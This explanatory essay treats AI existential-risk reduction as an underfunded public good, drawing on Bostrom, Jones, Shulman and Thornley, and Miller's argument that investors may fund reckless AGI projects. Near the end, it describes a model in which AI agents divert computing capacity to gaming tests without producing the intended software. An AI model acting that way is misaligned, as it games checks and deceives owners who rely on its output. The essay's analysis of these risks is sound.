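# Existential-risk reduction as a public good, and whether investors would slow AI before an intelligence explosion

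## Public goods, existential risk and the value of money after an explosion

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Protection against such a risk usually covers everyone on Earth, including people who paid nothing for it. According to well-developed economic theory, buyers who act separately tend to buy too little of such goods. More recently, economists have studied how savers and investors should behave if they expect AI that could make people many times richer or could kill them. The central question in both subjects is who pays for something that benefits or harms everyone.

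### Existential risks and intelligence explosions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or drastically and permanently limit what it could become. He classed even a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. An asteroid impact would be existential if it ended human life, which would probably take an asteroid more than a kilometre across. Bostrom estimated that one at least that large hits Earth about once every half a million years. Given enough warning, people would have a good chance of deflecting it with a nuclear-armed rocket. Bostrom thought that technology now poses greater risks than nature does. In one of the paper's examples, the makers of an AI far more capable than any human ask it to solve a mathematical problem,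 and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

An intelligence explosion is a sudden jump in AI capability that occurs when AI systems speed up the making of better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could also design better machines. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to build an AI system, that system helps to build its successor in six months, the next one takes three, and so on. In theory, any number of successive systems could be built this way in less than 24 months.

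How much of this depends on the shrinking intervals is the subject of work by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A common model makes the growth rate of capability, A, proportional to A^r:

dA/dt = kA^r

At r = 1 capability grows exponentially, and at any r above 1 it becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord points out that no such date can exist if each generation takes some fixed minimum time, however large the improvements, although capability could still grow faster than exponentially. Ord also doesn't expect capability to become infinite, since something will probably stop the real process first. Arguments about money don't depend on infinite growth. They require a large, quick rise in capability, and they also require the new capability to turn into goods and services that people consume, which is a step that is easy to overlook.

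### Who pays for a public good

A public good has two properties. One person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can keep others from enjoying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses a grain of rice and a streetlight as examples. Rice is a private good because it has neither property. If Bob eats the grain, Sally cannot, and Bob can lock it in a cupboard. A streetlight has both properties, since Bob cannot pay for a light outside his house and stop Sally next door from seeing by it. A fishery has only the second, because it is hard to keep boats off the open sea, but every fish one crew lands is gone for the others. Economists call a fishery a common resource. People usually overuse common resources, whereas they provide too little of public goods.

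Deflecting an asteroid is a public good in the strict sense because it protects everyone, including those who didn't pay, at no extra cost per person. A shelter may save a few people in a catastrophe, but its owner can charge for places and turn others away. Lowering the chance of the catastrophe itself helps everyone, which is why Bostrom described reductions in existential risks as "global public goods" that "may therefore be undersupplied by the market". The size of any shortfall depends on how much safety is worth to each possible payer, which has to be estimated separately.

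The standard for "too little" is a rule about the efficient amount. Everyone enjoys each unit of a public good, so the value of one more unit is the sum of what it is worth to each person, and it makes sense to go on buying for as long as that sum exceeds the cost. The efficient amount, Q, is therefore the one at which

MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = MC(Q)

Here marginal benefit (MB) is what one more unit is worth to a given person, and marginal cost (MC) is what that unit costs to produce. Someone who buys alone and cares only about their own benefit leaves everyone else's out of the sum, so they stop much sooner, at the amount where MBᵢ(Q) = MC(Q).

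In *Lecture 3–Allocation and Distribution*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom (2002) considers two people who each get √Y of benefit from Y units of a public good that costs 1 per unit. Each person's marginal benefit is 1/(2√Y). A person who controls all the money and ignores the other buys until this equals 1, which happens at a quarter of a unit. The efficient amount is one unit, where the two marginal benefits add up to 1. With ten such people and enough money to pay for it, the efficient amount rises to 25 units, but a lone buyer would still buy only a quarter of a unit.

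Having many buyers mostly does not make up for the small size of each purchase, because each buyer gives less when the others give more. The economist Stefanie Stantcheva (2021), in *Lecture 8*, imagines two people with 100 each to divide between private spending and fireworks that both can watch. Given the preferences in the example, the best contribution for either of them is (100 − 2F)/3, where F is what the other gives, so each extra unit from one leads the other to give two-thirds of a unit less. They settle at 20 each, or 40 in total, against an efficient total of about 67. With a hundred people, the total rises only to about 50, while the efficient total rises to about 3,333. Each person then gives about half of one per cent of their budget instead of the efficient third.

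Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others. Suppose Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to set up. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally. So neither pays, and they don't get the station even though both wanted it.

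People can contribute to a public good without spending money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes giving up resources for a shared good from holding back from something harmful, such as polluting. Reducing existential risk can involve either. A country gives up resources when it pays for a telescope to look for asteroids, and a firm holds back when it delays a dangerous AI system. The firm alone loses the sales, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the added safety.

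Real people are less selfish than Bob and Sally. In a laboratory game that Stantcheva describes, each of five players has ten tokens. A player gets a dollar for each token they keep, while each token they put into a common pot pays fifty cents to each of the five players, or $2.50 in total. Purely selfish players would keep every token. The actual subjects contributed about half, although they contributed less as the game was repeated. So the theory is better at predicting that people will contribute too little than that they will contribute nothing. The generosity seen in a group of five may not extend to billions of strangers, though, because one person's contribution makes less difference in a very large group and it is harder for others to notice who has not contributed.

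A national government can get round the problem by taxing everybody, but no government can tax the world. In his Nobel lecture, *Climate change*, the economist William Nordhaus (2018) describes this as the main difference between national and global public goods. Each nation enjoys only a small fraction of the benefits of its own efforts, so even a perfectly democratic nation acting in its own interest would do very little. Under international law, a majority of countries cannot make the rest share the cost. Nordhaus found two partial exceptions in the handling of trade disputes and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. In both, the benefits far outweighed the costs and the countries had built effective institutions for cooperating.

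The efficient amount of a public good can depend on who has the money. In another of Bergstrom's examples, one member of a household cares more about the shared good than the other does. The efficient share of the household's resources to spend on it ranges from a half to two-thirds, depending on how the two divide the rest. What people will give up for a public good depends on what money is worth to them, and that changes as they get richer.

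### What a dollar is worth to someone rich

Marginal utility is the extra wellbeing a person gets from one more unit of consumption. For someone who is hungry it is high, and for a millionaire it is low. Economists often write it as

u'(c) = c^(−γ)

where c is consumption and γ (gamma), the curvature, sets how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. If today's consumption counts as 1, marginal utility today is also 1, whatever the value of γ. After a rise in consumption it comes to the following fractions of today's level:

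| Consumption compared with today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 times | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
| 100 times | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

A small change in γ matters little while consumption grows by a few per cent a year, but it would make a huge difference in an intelligence explosion. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) takes as its benchmark for a good outcome an AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. If consumption grew at 30% a year, people would be ten times richer in just under nine years. At γ = 2, a dollar would then bring them a hundredth of the wellbeing it brings now, so someone who gave up a dollar today would need a hundred dollars back to break even. This is the starting point of the argument for an investment pause, a fall in AI funding that comes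 from investors' own calculations.

The same reasoning yields a rule for interest rates. A person who saves a dollar gives up its marginal utility today and gets back the dollar plus interest later. Three things make the later money less attractive: people are impatient, they might not be alive to spend it, and if they are richer by then they will need it less. The interest has to make up for all three, so that

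r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ (rho) is impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption. The equation is the Ramsey rule with an added term for extinction. For yearly percentages, it is a good approximation when the numbers are small.

If impatience is 1% a year, there is no risk of extinction, growth is 2% and γ = 2, the interest rate is 1 + 0 + 4, or 5%. If people come to believe that AI will raise growth to 5% and carry a 1% chance of extinction each year, the rate rises to 1 + 1 + 10, or 12%. Growth accounts for six of the seven extra points. With γ = 1, the same beliefs would give a rate of only 7%.

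Chow and colleagues stress that hopes of riches and fears of extinction both raise the interest rate, because both give people less reason to save. A high rate would not by itself show which of the two savers expected. The simple rule also leaves out uncertainty. People who cannot tell whether they will be rich or poor in ten years may save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate.

The term h connects the rule to public goods. Savers who fear extinction will demand a higher return or spend their money now, but neither response reduces the danger. Reducing h costs money or profit, and a saver who pays for it also makes everyone else safer, so that saver is in the same position as Bob with the radio station.

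One claim is that people, firms and countries acting separately will spend too little on reducing existential risk, because each bears the full cost of its own mitigation but receives only a small fraction of the benefit. The other is that investors who expect an intelligence explosion to make everyone rich, including non-investors, may stop funding AI just before the explosion, because they would be giving up consumption now for returns they would hardly need.

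## Why each payer buys too little safety

### What one chance in a million is worth

Suppose a project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. How much anyone should pay for it depends on whose lives they count. The round figures below are illustrative.

Economists put a dollar value on small risks by looking at what people pay to avoid them. If a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. People in poor countries have less money to spend on safety, so the illustration uses $10 million for each American and an average of $1 million per person worldwide.

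| Payer | What the payer stands to lose | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| All of humanity | 8 billion lives at $1 million each | $8 billion |
| The United States | 340 million lives at $10 million each | $3.4 billion |
| A large firm | 100,000 shareholders' lives at $10 million each, plus $1 trillion of future profit | $2 million |
| One American | One life at $10 million | $10 |

If the project costs $1 million, the firm gains by paying for it alone. At $1 billion, the firm would refuse, but the United States would still gain a net $2.4 billion by paying. At $5 billion, the United States would refuse too, although the project is worth $8 billion to humanity.

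The firm counts only one four-thousandth of the project's value, and it would count half as much if its managers ignored their shareholders' survival and looked only at profit. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but counts 42.5% of the value, because Americans can afford to pay more for safety. A country of 3.4 million equally rich people would pay at most $34 million for the project. Free-riding should therefore distort a superpower's decisions much less than a small country's or a firm's. Even so, two rich countries that would each gain from paying $1 billion may each wait for the other to pay.

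### Leigh's five causes

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave a fuller explanation in his Giblin Lecture of May 2026, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He names five causes of underinvestment. The first is that people not yet born would lose the most from extinction but cannot vote, buy insurance or pay anyone to protect them. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if a life never begins, and Leigh accepts that this cause matters only to those who think it is. For them, even the $8 billion in the table is far too low.

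Nordhaus also described free-riding between countries. Each government can hope that others will pay for safer laboratories or monitoring for new diseases.

Leigh also blames the incentives for innovation. In the lecture's simple model, the chance of extinction rises with the world's dangerous capability and falls with its defensive capacity. A developer who adds to dangerous capability by building a more powerful AI system can sell the system or gain a military advantage from it, but much of the benefit of adding to defensive capacity goes to rivals and later generations. Dangerous capability may therefore grow faster than defensive capacity, even while spending on both rises.

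The probabilities are also uncertain. A government can work out how many firefighters it needs because it has long records of house fires, which affect about one house in 300 each year. It has no such record for human extinction. Leigh worries that estimates may be too low and that some dangers may not have occurred to anyone yet. With so little evidence, estimates could just as easily be too high, and an official who doesn't want to spend the money can always find a lower one to quote.

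The last cause is political. Voters can see a government rescue people from a disaster, but they can't see a disaster it prevented. Despite the warnings from SARS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. Voters also have little reason to study remote dangers, because a single vote has almost no effect.

A world government with the power to tax would end free-riding between countries. But it would still face uncertain probabilities and impatient voters, and future generations would still have no vote. So a shortfall in spending is not in itself evidence of free-riding.

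### How much mitigation would be worth buying

Mitigation is spending or restraint that lowers existential risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much mitigation people should want for their own sake, leaving out future generations. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but it is sensible because it protects decades of remaining life. Spread over twenty years, it comes to 5–6% of GDP a year, which is the most that removing the whole 1% risk could be worth.

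Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. As Jones says, the comparison is only suggestive, because nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

Money might remove only part of the risk, so Jones builds a model in which people choose how much to spend. They should stop when the last dollar costs them as much wellbeing as the extra chance of survival brings. This gives

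s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation, δ (delta) is the risk of extinction, v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses 1% for δ, 180 for v and a cautious 0.01 for η. The product of these three values is 1.8%.

The full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline case there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering it from 1% to 0.75%. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present population, the best amount would be 29.5% of GDP a year.

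Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different ones. For example, the initial risk varied between 0% and 2%, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

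These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life. On the baseline assumptions, a population that gave up a year's income, or $85,000 each, would cut everyone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The discrepancy arises because the model's equation counts only one year of lost consumption against the benefit, although people would pay for ten years. With all ten years counted, the other baseline assumptions justify no spending against a 1% risk. They justify some spending once the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at a 5% risk they justify about 8% of GDP a year. The same correction lowers the 1.8% to about 0.2% a year, and it must also lower the share of runs that support spending 1% of GDP.

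A risk of 5% has some support among AI researchers. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. But they were estimating long-run risk, and Jones's model covers a decade.

A simpler calculation gives the break-even point for spending 1% of GDP on safety. For the United States, that is about $290 billion a year, or $2.9 trillion over a decade. If each one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth $3.4 billion to Americans, the spending breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 850 in a million, or roughly a twelfth of a 1% risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years, that would break even by removing about 3% of a 1% risk. Nobody has the data to say for certain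 that the money could do this, but the required cut is much smaller than the baseline model suggests.

Another approach is to ask how much danger people should accept in return for wealth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and can choose AI that raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, at some risk of immediate extinction. If impatience is 1% a year, the planner would accept a 69% chance of extinction at γ = 1, but only about seven chances in a million at γ = 2. The answers differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling at γ = 2. People who are already comfortable are close to it, so extra wealth can add little, while extinction would take everything they have.

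Growiec and Prettner conclude that the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer and that the world now spends far too little. The accepted risk of seven in a million is extreme, though, and depends on how far above bare subsistence people live today. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If it were 50 times subsistence, the planner would accept a risk of about 0.7%. Most of the surveyed researchers expect a risk well above that, so the case for paying to reduce it still holds at γ = 2.

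### What the world spends now

No official accounts of AI safety spending exist, so an estimate has to combine several sources. Philanthropy is the best-documented part. The grantmakers in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest, gave about $0.55 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals include some double counting because a few of the grantmakers fund one another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

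AI companies also do safety research, but its cost is harder to estimate. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety in a sample week in July 2026. The company classed work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so the true share may be higher. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent at least an estimated $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $350 million, or $0.7 billion a year. This rough figure leaves out salaries and assumes that the sample week was typical. The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes that Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. In the prospectus,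 the company acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

Philanthropy and Anthropic together spend about $2.5 billion a year on AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's funding, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If governments now match the philanthropists, and two other companies each spend as much as Anthropic, the total is nearly $6 billion. A reasonable range for 2026 is $2.5 billion to $6 billion, or 0.01% to 0.02% of US GDP.

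This is a small fraction of the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify, and an even smaller fraction of what investors spend on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private AI investment in the United States in 2025 at $285.9 billion, about 1% of US GDP. Countries sometimes spend on that scale to prevent a shared harm. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari cites an estimate by Busch and Hsu (2023) that the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change.

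Funding for AI safety may also be insecure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the largest donors hold much of their wealth in AI investments. If so, a collapse in the value of AI companies would also shrink the safety budget.

### How separate efforts combine

So far the argument has assumed that every dollar spent on safety adds to the total, but some kinds of safety work differently. Suppose three laboratories make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. If efforts add up, the world gets 16 units of safety. If safety depends on the weakest contributor, it gets 2, and if only the best single effort matters, it gets 9. One more unit from the middle laboratory increases the world's safety only in the first case.

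The success of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, depends mostly on the best single effort. Once one team finds and publishes a reliable method, everyone else can copy it. Several teams are still better than one because nobody knows in advance which will succeed, so their efforts partly add up during the search. But a developer may leave the method out if it makes a system slower or more expensive, and the world then depends on whichever developer cares least about safety.

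Security is closer to the weakest-contributor case. If five laboratories hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs to break into only one. The best-protected laboratory could double its security budget without making the theft any less likely.

Each developer's restraint can reduce the total risk by about the same amount, or one careless developer's restraint can matter far more than the others'. If each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if any one of them stops. If one of the five is careless and has a 20% chance instead, the combined risk is 23.2%. It falls only to 22.4% if a careful developer stops, but to 4.9% if the careless one meets the others' standard.

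In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) adds that if the United States limits AI development, other countries may see an opening and take more risk by speeding up their own. She thinks the temptation would be greatest where the immediate economic benefits would improve people's wellbeing the most, which will often be in poorer countries. One country's restraint could then increase the overall risk.

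When the best single effort is enough, one large payer can solve the problem alone, and the United States would have reason to pay up to $3.4 billion for a discovery that lowered the risk by one in a million. When everything depends on the weakest contributor, the main difficulty may be trust. For example, two laboratories might each lose 1 by holding back and each gain 3 in safety if both do so. A laboratory that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too, since it ends up with 2 instead of 0. If it expects the other to press ahead, it does best by pressing ahead as well. Neither gains by free-riding, but each needs to be confident that the other will hold back. A laboratory would still be tempted to cheat if it could win more than 2 in extra sales by carrying on while its rival waits.

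Anthropic's position in 2026 resembles this example. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, the company's filing for a stock market listing showed that it was willing to let outside evaluators in on its own, but treated the rest of its chief executive's plan for slowing AI development as requiring the whole industry to act together. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would expect its figures, including the division of computing power, to change if the industry coordinated in this way.

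### How much of the shortfall is free-riding

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if they consider only their own citizens. They apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They propose a decade of work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI, including better protective equipment, testing wastewater for new diseases and research on AI alignment. They expect this work to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

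Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets all the benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About $510 billion of it goes to Americans who are already alive.

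If this is right, free-riding between countries explains little of the present shortfall, at least for the United States, because the programme's benefits to Americans alone exceed its cost. The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the coming decade and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the benefits to Americans would fall below the cost if the true reduction were less than about 0.06 percentage points.

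Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of the price of a one-in-a-million cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply $400 million, while Jones's baseline assumptions imply about $8 billion for an economy the size of America's, even for the first dollars spent. If the price is $400 million, the United States is spending less than its own interest justifies, but at $8 billion it has no selfish reason to pay, and the world as a whole would barely break even. Jones's assumption seems too pessimistic for a field that is still small, since the first few billion dollars can go to the most promising work, but nobody has measured the price for AI.

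The evidence about asteroids is better. Chevalier estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them, including a NASA mission that changed an asteroid's path in 2022. Chevalier's rough guess is that this spending halved the risk that an asteroid will destroy the United States or a large part of it. Over ten years, that lowers each American's chance of dying this way by about 12 in a million. Each one-in-a-million cut therefore costs $250 million, or about $0.75 million for each American life saved. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses as the value of a life ten years from now.

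A low price per life shows underspending only if further spending would have worked about as well, which Chevalier assumes for the calculation. Otherwise, the country may just have found a bargain. If the assumption is roughly correct, neglect of foreigners explains little of the underspending, because the calculation leaves them out. Public opposition doesn't explain it either. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it.

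Chevalier suggests that people may want protection but struggle to judge whether their government is buying enough against a very unlikely event. This would be harder still with AI, where even experts disagree about the odds. Another possibility is that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of everyone's individual deaths, a question Lashkari also raises. Jones's method, like Shulman and Thornley's, adds up what people would pay to avoid their own deaths. Much of the evidence on what people pay comes from purchases like car safety, where the buyer gets most of the protection, so it may not apply to a danger that everyone shares.

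Some of what looks like government failure is free-riding by voters. Every American would gain from a better policy, but anyone who spends months campaigning for it gives up all of that time and gets the same tiny share of the benefit as everyone else. The same incentive keeps a small country from paying for safety.

The evidence of free-riding is stronger among other countries. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. The theory predicts this pattern when one or two rich payers have already acted. But low spending can have other causes. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety groups in China have almost no money, even though the country has 539 billionaires. The article attributes this largely to charity rules that make it difficult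 for donors to fund independent organisations.

Free-riding by large countries would matter more once they had paid for the cheap projects. In Jones's model, each further dollar removes a fixed share of the remaining removable risk. A payer who counts 42.5% of the benefit would therefore stop spending with about 2.4 times as much removable risk left as humanity as a whole would choose. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion project that lowers the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. On their cautious figures, the project would not be worth funding for the United States alone, but it would be for a group of countries that agreed to split the cost.

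## Why AI firms and their investors undervalue survival

In the earlier example, a large firm would pay $2 million for a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk, and half of that came from its shareholders' wish to stay alive. This $1 million may be an overestimate. Managers watch the share price because it determines how cheaply the company can raise money, and investors may have no reason to pay less for shares in a company that could kill them, and on some assumptions would pay more.

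### What a share price leaves out

The economist James D. Miller makes this argument in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), a chapter about a company that tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human across intellectual work. He considers three outcomes. The company may fail and lose its investors' money. It may succeed and make them rich while money keeps its value. Or the AI may improve itself so fast that money loses its value, which Miller calls "foom". After foom, everyone might be dead, or so rich that their old savings are trivial, or subject to new rulers who hand out wealth regardless of who owned what before.

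In all of these futures, what an investor bought beforehand makes no difference to how they live afterwards. Suppose an investor is choosing between the company's shares and a government bond. The shares do better if the company gets rich, and the bond does better if the company fails. After an intelligence explosion both are worth nothing, so the investor can ignore that possibility when comparing them.

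The argument applies to small investors, whose purchases change neither the share price nor what the company does. Almost every investor in a large company is small in this sense. Miller would count Bill Gates as a small investor in IBM even if Gates owned $100 million of its stock.

The figures in the following table are illustrative. Each project turns $100 into $400 if it makes its investors rich and into nothing if it fails, while a bond returns the $100. The first row shows the investor's gain or loss compared with buying the bond, and the other rows show the chance of each outcome.

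| | Project fails | Investors get rich | Money becomes worthless | Everyone dies | Average gain over the bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the bond | −$100 | +$300 | $0 | $0 | |
| Cautious project | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | −$20 |
| Reckless project | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | +$20 |

The reckless project is no more likely to make anyone rich. It only replaces half of the ordinary failures with outcomes in which the bond would have been useless too. An investor who ignores the "money becomes worthless" and "everyone dies" columns calculates that the reckless project has a one-in-three chance of riches instead of one in five. By that calculation, $100 in the reckless project returns $133 on average and $100 in the cautious one returns $80, so the investor turns down the cautious project and buys into the reckless one.

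Someone whose decision determined whether the project went ahead would choose differently. At $10 million a life, a 20% chance of dying costs that person at least $2 million, far more than a $20 gain.

In the interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Miller put the point more starkly. He imagines an entrepreneur who cannot raise money for a harmless research plan because investors think other shares will probably do better. The entrepreneur then redesigns the plan so that every failure destroys humanity, and can truthfully tell investors that other shares are very unlikely to do better.

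In a comment printed with the chapter, the economist Robin Hanson accepted Miller's logic that a share price reflects what investors expect a company to pay in the worlds where money still has value, whereas people care about all the worlds they might end up in. He objected to Miller's assumptions.

The assumption that the bond's return is fixed deserves more attention. An investor could also spend the $100 this year, which would be better than funding either project. Each project has a 20% chance of returning $400, so it pays back $80 on average when every outcome is counted. The reckless project beats the bond only because it reduces the bond's value, leaving a 40% chance that the $100 will buy nothing. Savers who knew this would demand about $167 from a bond that costs $100, for the same reason that a risk of extinction raises the interest rate in the Ramsey rule. The bond would then return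 more than the reckless project's $133.

So a chance of killing everyone helps a company raise money only while interest rates don't reflect the danger. The correction matters most for Miller's most extreme example, in which a company gives up a plan with equal chances of riches and failure for one with a 98% chance of foom, a 1% chance of riches and a 1% chance of failure. Miller concludes that investors should be equally willing to fund either plan, since the shares still beat the bond in half of the cases without a foom. But once savers compare the shares with spending the money now, the second plan is worth only a fiftieth as much as the first.

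After the correction, a company can still replace a risk of bankruptcy with a risk of extinction without lowering its share price. If the deadly plan is even slightly cheaper, investors will prefer it. They do so in another of Miller's examples, where one plan risks an intelligence explosion that creates a utopia and the other risks one that kills everyone.

Miller also suggests that investors might dislike a company that is too good at safety. Suppose it could build an AI that creates a utopia in which money is worthless. Once the AI existed, everyone, including shareholders, would want the utopia, so the company could not credibly promise to earn profits instead. To raise money, it might deliberately make its AI incompatible with the known methods for making AI friendly. This is the least convincing part of the chapter, because it requires a company that can choose exactly between making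 profits and creating a utopia, and investors who are sure of this in advance.

### Owners and staff would die too

Investors presumably want to live, and they could refuse to fund a company that might kill them. When Muehlhauser raised this, Miller answered with a story about a mine that probably contains a precious metal, but where digging might wake a monster that would destroy civilisation. An investor who refuses to fund the digging achieves almost nothing, because the miners can get the money from someone who doesn't believe in monsters, and if they can't, another company or an army will dig there eventually. A selfish investor should consider how much their own investment changes the chance of extinction, and for most investors that change is close to zero.

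Suppose a company needs $10 billion for a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the risk falls in proportion to any shortfall in funding. An investor who withholds $10,000 lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. That reduction is worth $1 to an investor who values their own life at $10 million, but $800 million to humanity at the average of $1 million per person used earlier. Even if other people replaced 999 of every 1,000 dollars withheld, the refusal would still be worth $800,000 to the world.

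An altruistic investor should therefore refuse, but a selfish one has no reason to. Miller doubted that many people would act on such small changes in probability. Many who believed that donating to a particular AI research institute would improve humanity's chances, including Miller, still spent money on holidays, sweets and video games.

Like a single investor, one engineer among thousands changes the risk very little. But a few leading researchers may be much harder to replace than a few million dollars, so their refusal to take part could reduce the risk more than an investor's.

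A person who controls a company cannot treat its risks as given. Hanson made this point against Miller, arguing that an ambitious AI project was more likely to come from a private firm than from a publicly traded one. According to figures he cited, 83.2% of private American firms had a controlling shareholder as manager, and such an owner would probably consider futures in which money is worthless. The leading AI companies include both private and publicly traded firms. Anthropic grew as a private company but has now filed for a stock market listing.

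A rich controlling owner who cared only about living well, and whose decision alone determined the danger, would be extremely cautious. Suppose the owner already consumes 1,000 times the subsistence level, below which life is not worth living. At γ = 2, the owner's wellbeing is then 99.9% of the most that any amount of wealth could provide, and doubling consumption raises it to 99.95%. For that gain, the owner should accept a chance of death of no more than about one in 2,000.

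Founders may want things besides money, such as being the first to build AGI or deciding how people use it, and these goals don't necessarily become less appealing as founders get richer. Founders may also believe that someone else will build the dangerous system if they don't.

Hanson's main objection was that Miller's assumptions were "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". In Miller's chapter, a single company builds an entire AGI in one go and remakes the world before anyone can react. Hanson instead expected an industry in which each company makes a small part of the product, competes with others that make the same part, and improves it gradually. Miller conceded that the analysis was worthless to anyone who put a low enough probability on a sudden explosion, and that the history of technology somewhat supported Hanson's view. But Miller thought there was a significant chance that an AI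 would go from human level to far above it within days.

Hanson's industry would still have a less dramatic version of the problem, because each company would keep the profit from its own product while adding a little to the common danger. The case for worrying about investors' incentives therefore doesn't depend on an overnight intelligence explosion or on money losing its value.

### A danger that cancels out

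*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy without an intelligence explosion in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents do some useful work but divert some capacity to a task their owners never wanted, such as getting good scores on tests without producing the software the tests were meant to check. The more capacity they divert across the whole economy, the greater the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income.

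The model has two dates. At the first, households have a fixed amount of resources, which they can consume or use to install AI capacity. Each additional unit of capacity takes more resources to install than the one before. At the second date, the agents divide the capacity between useful work and the unauthorised task, and firms hire workers and produce goods. If the disaster then happens, only a fraction ρ of output is left, and wages and dividends shrink in the same proportion.

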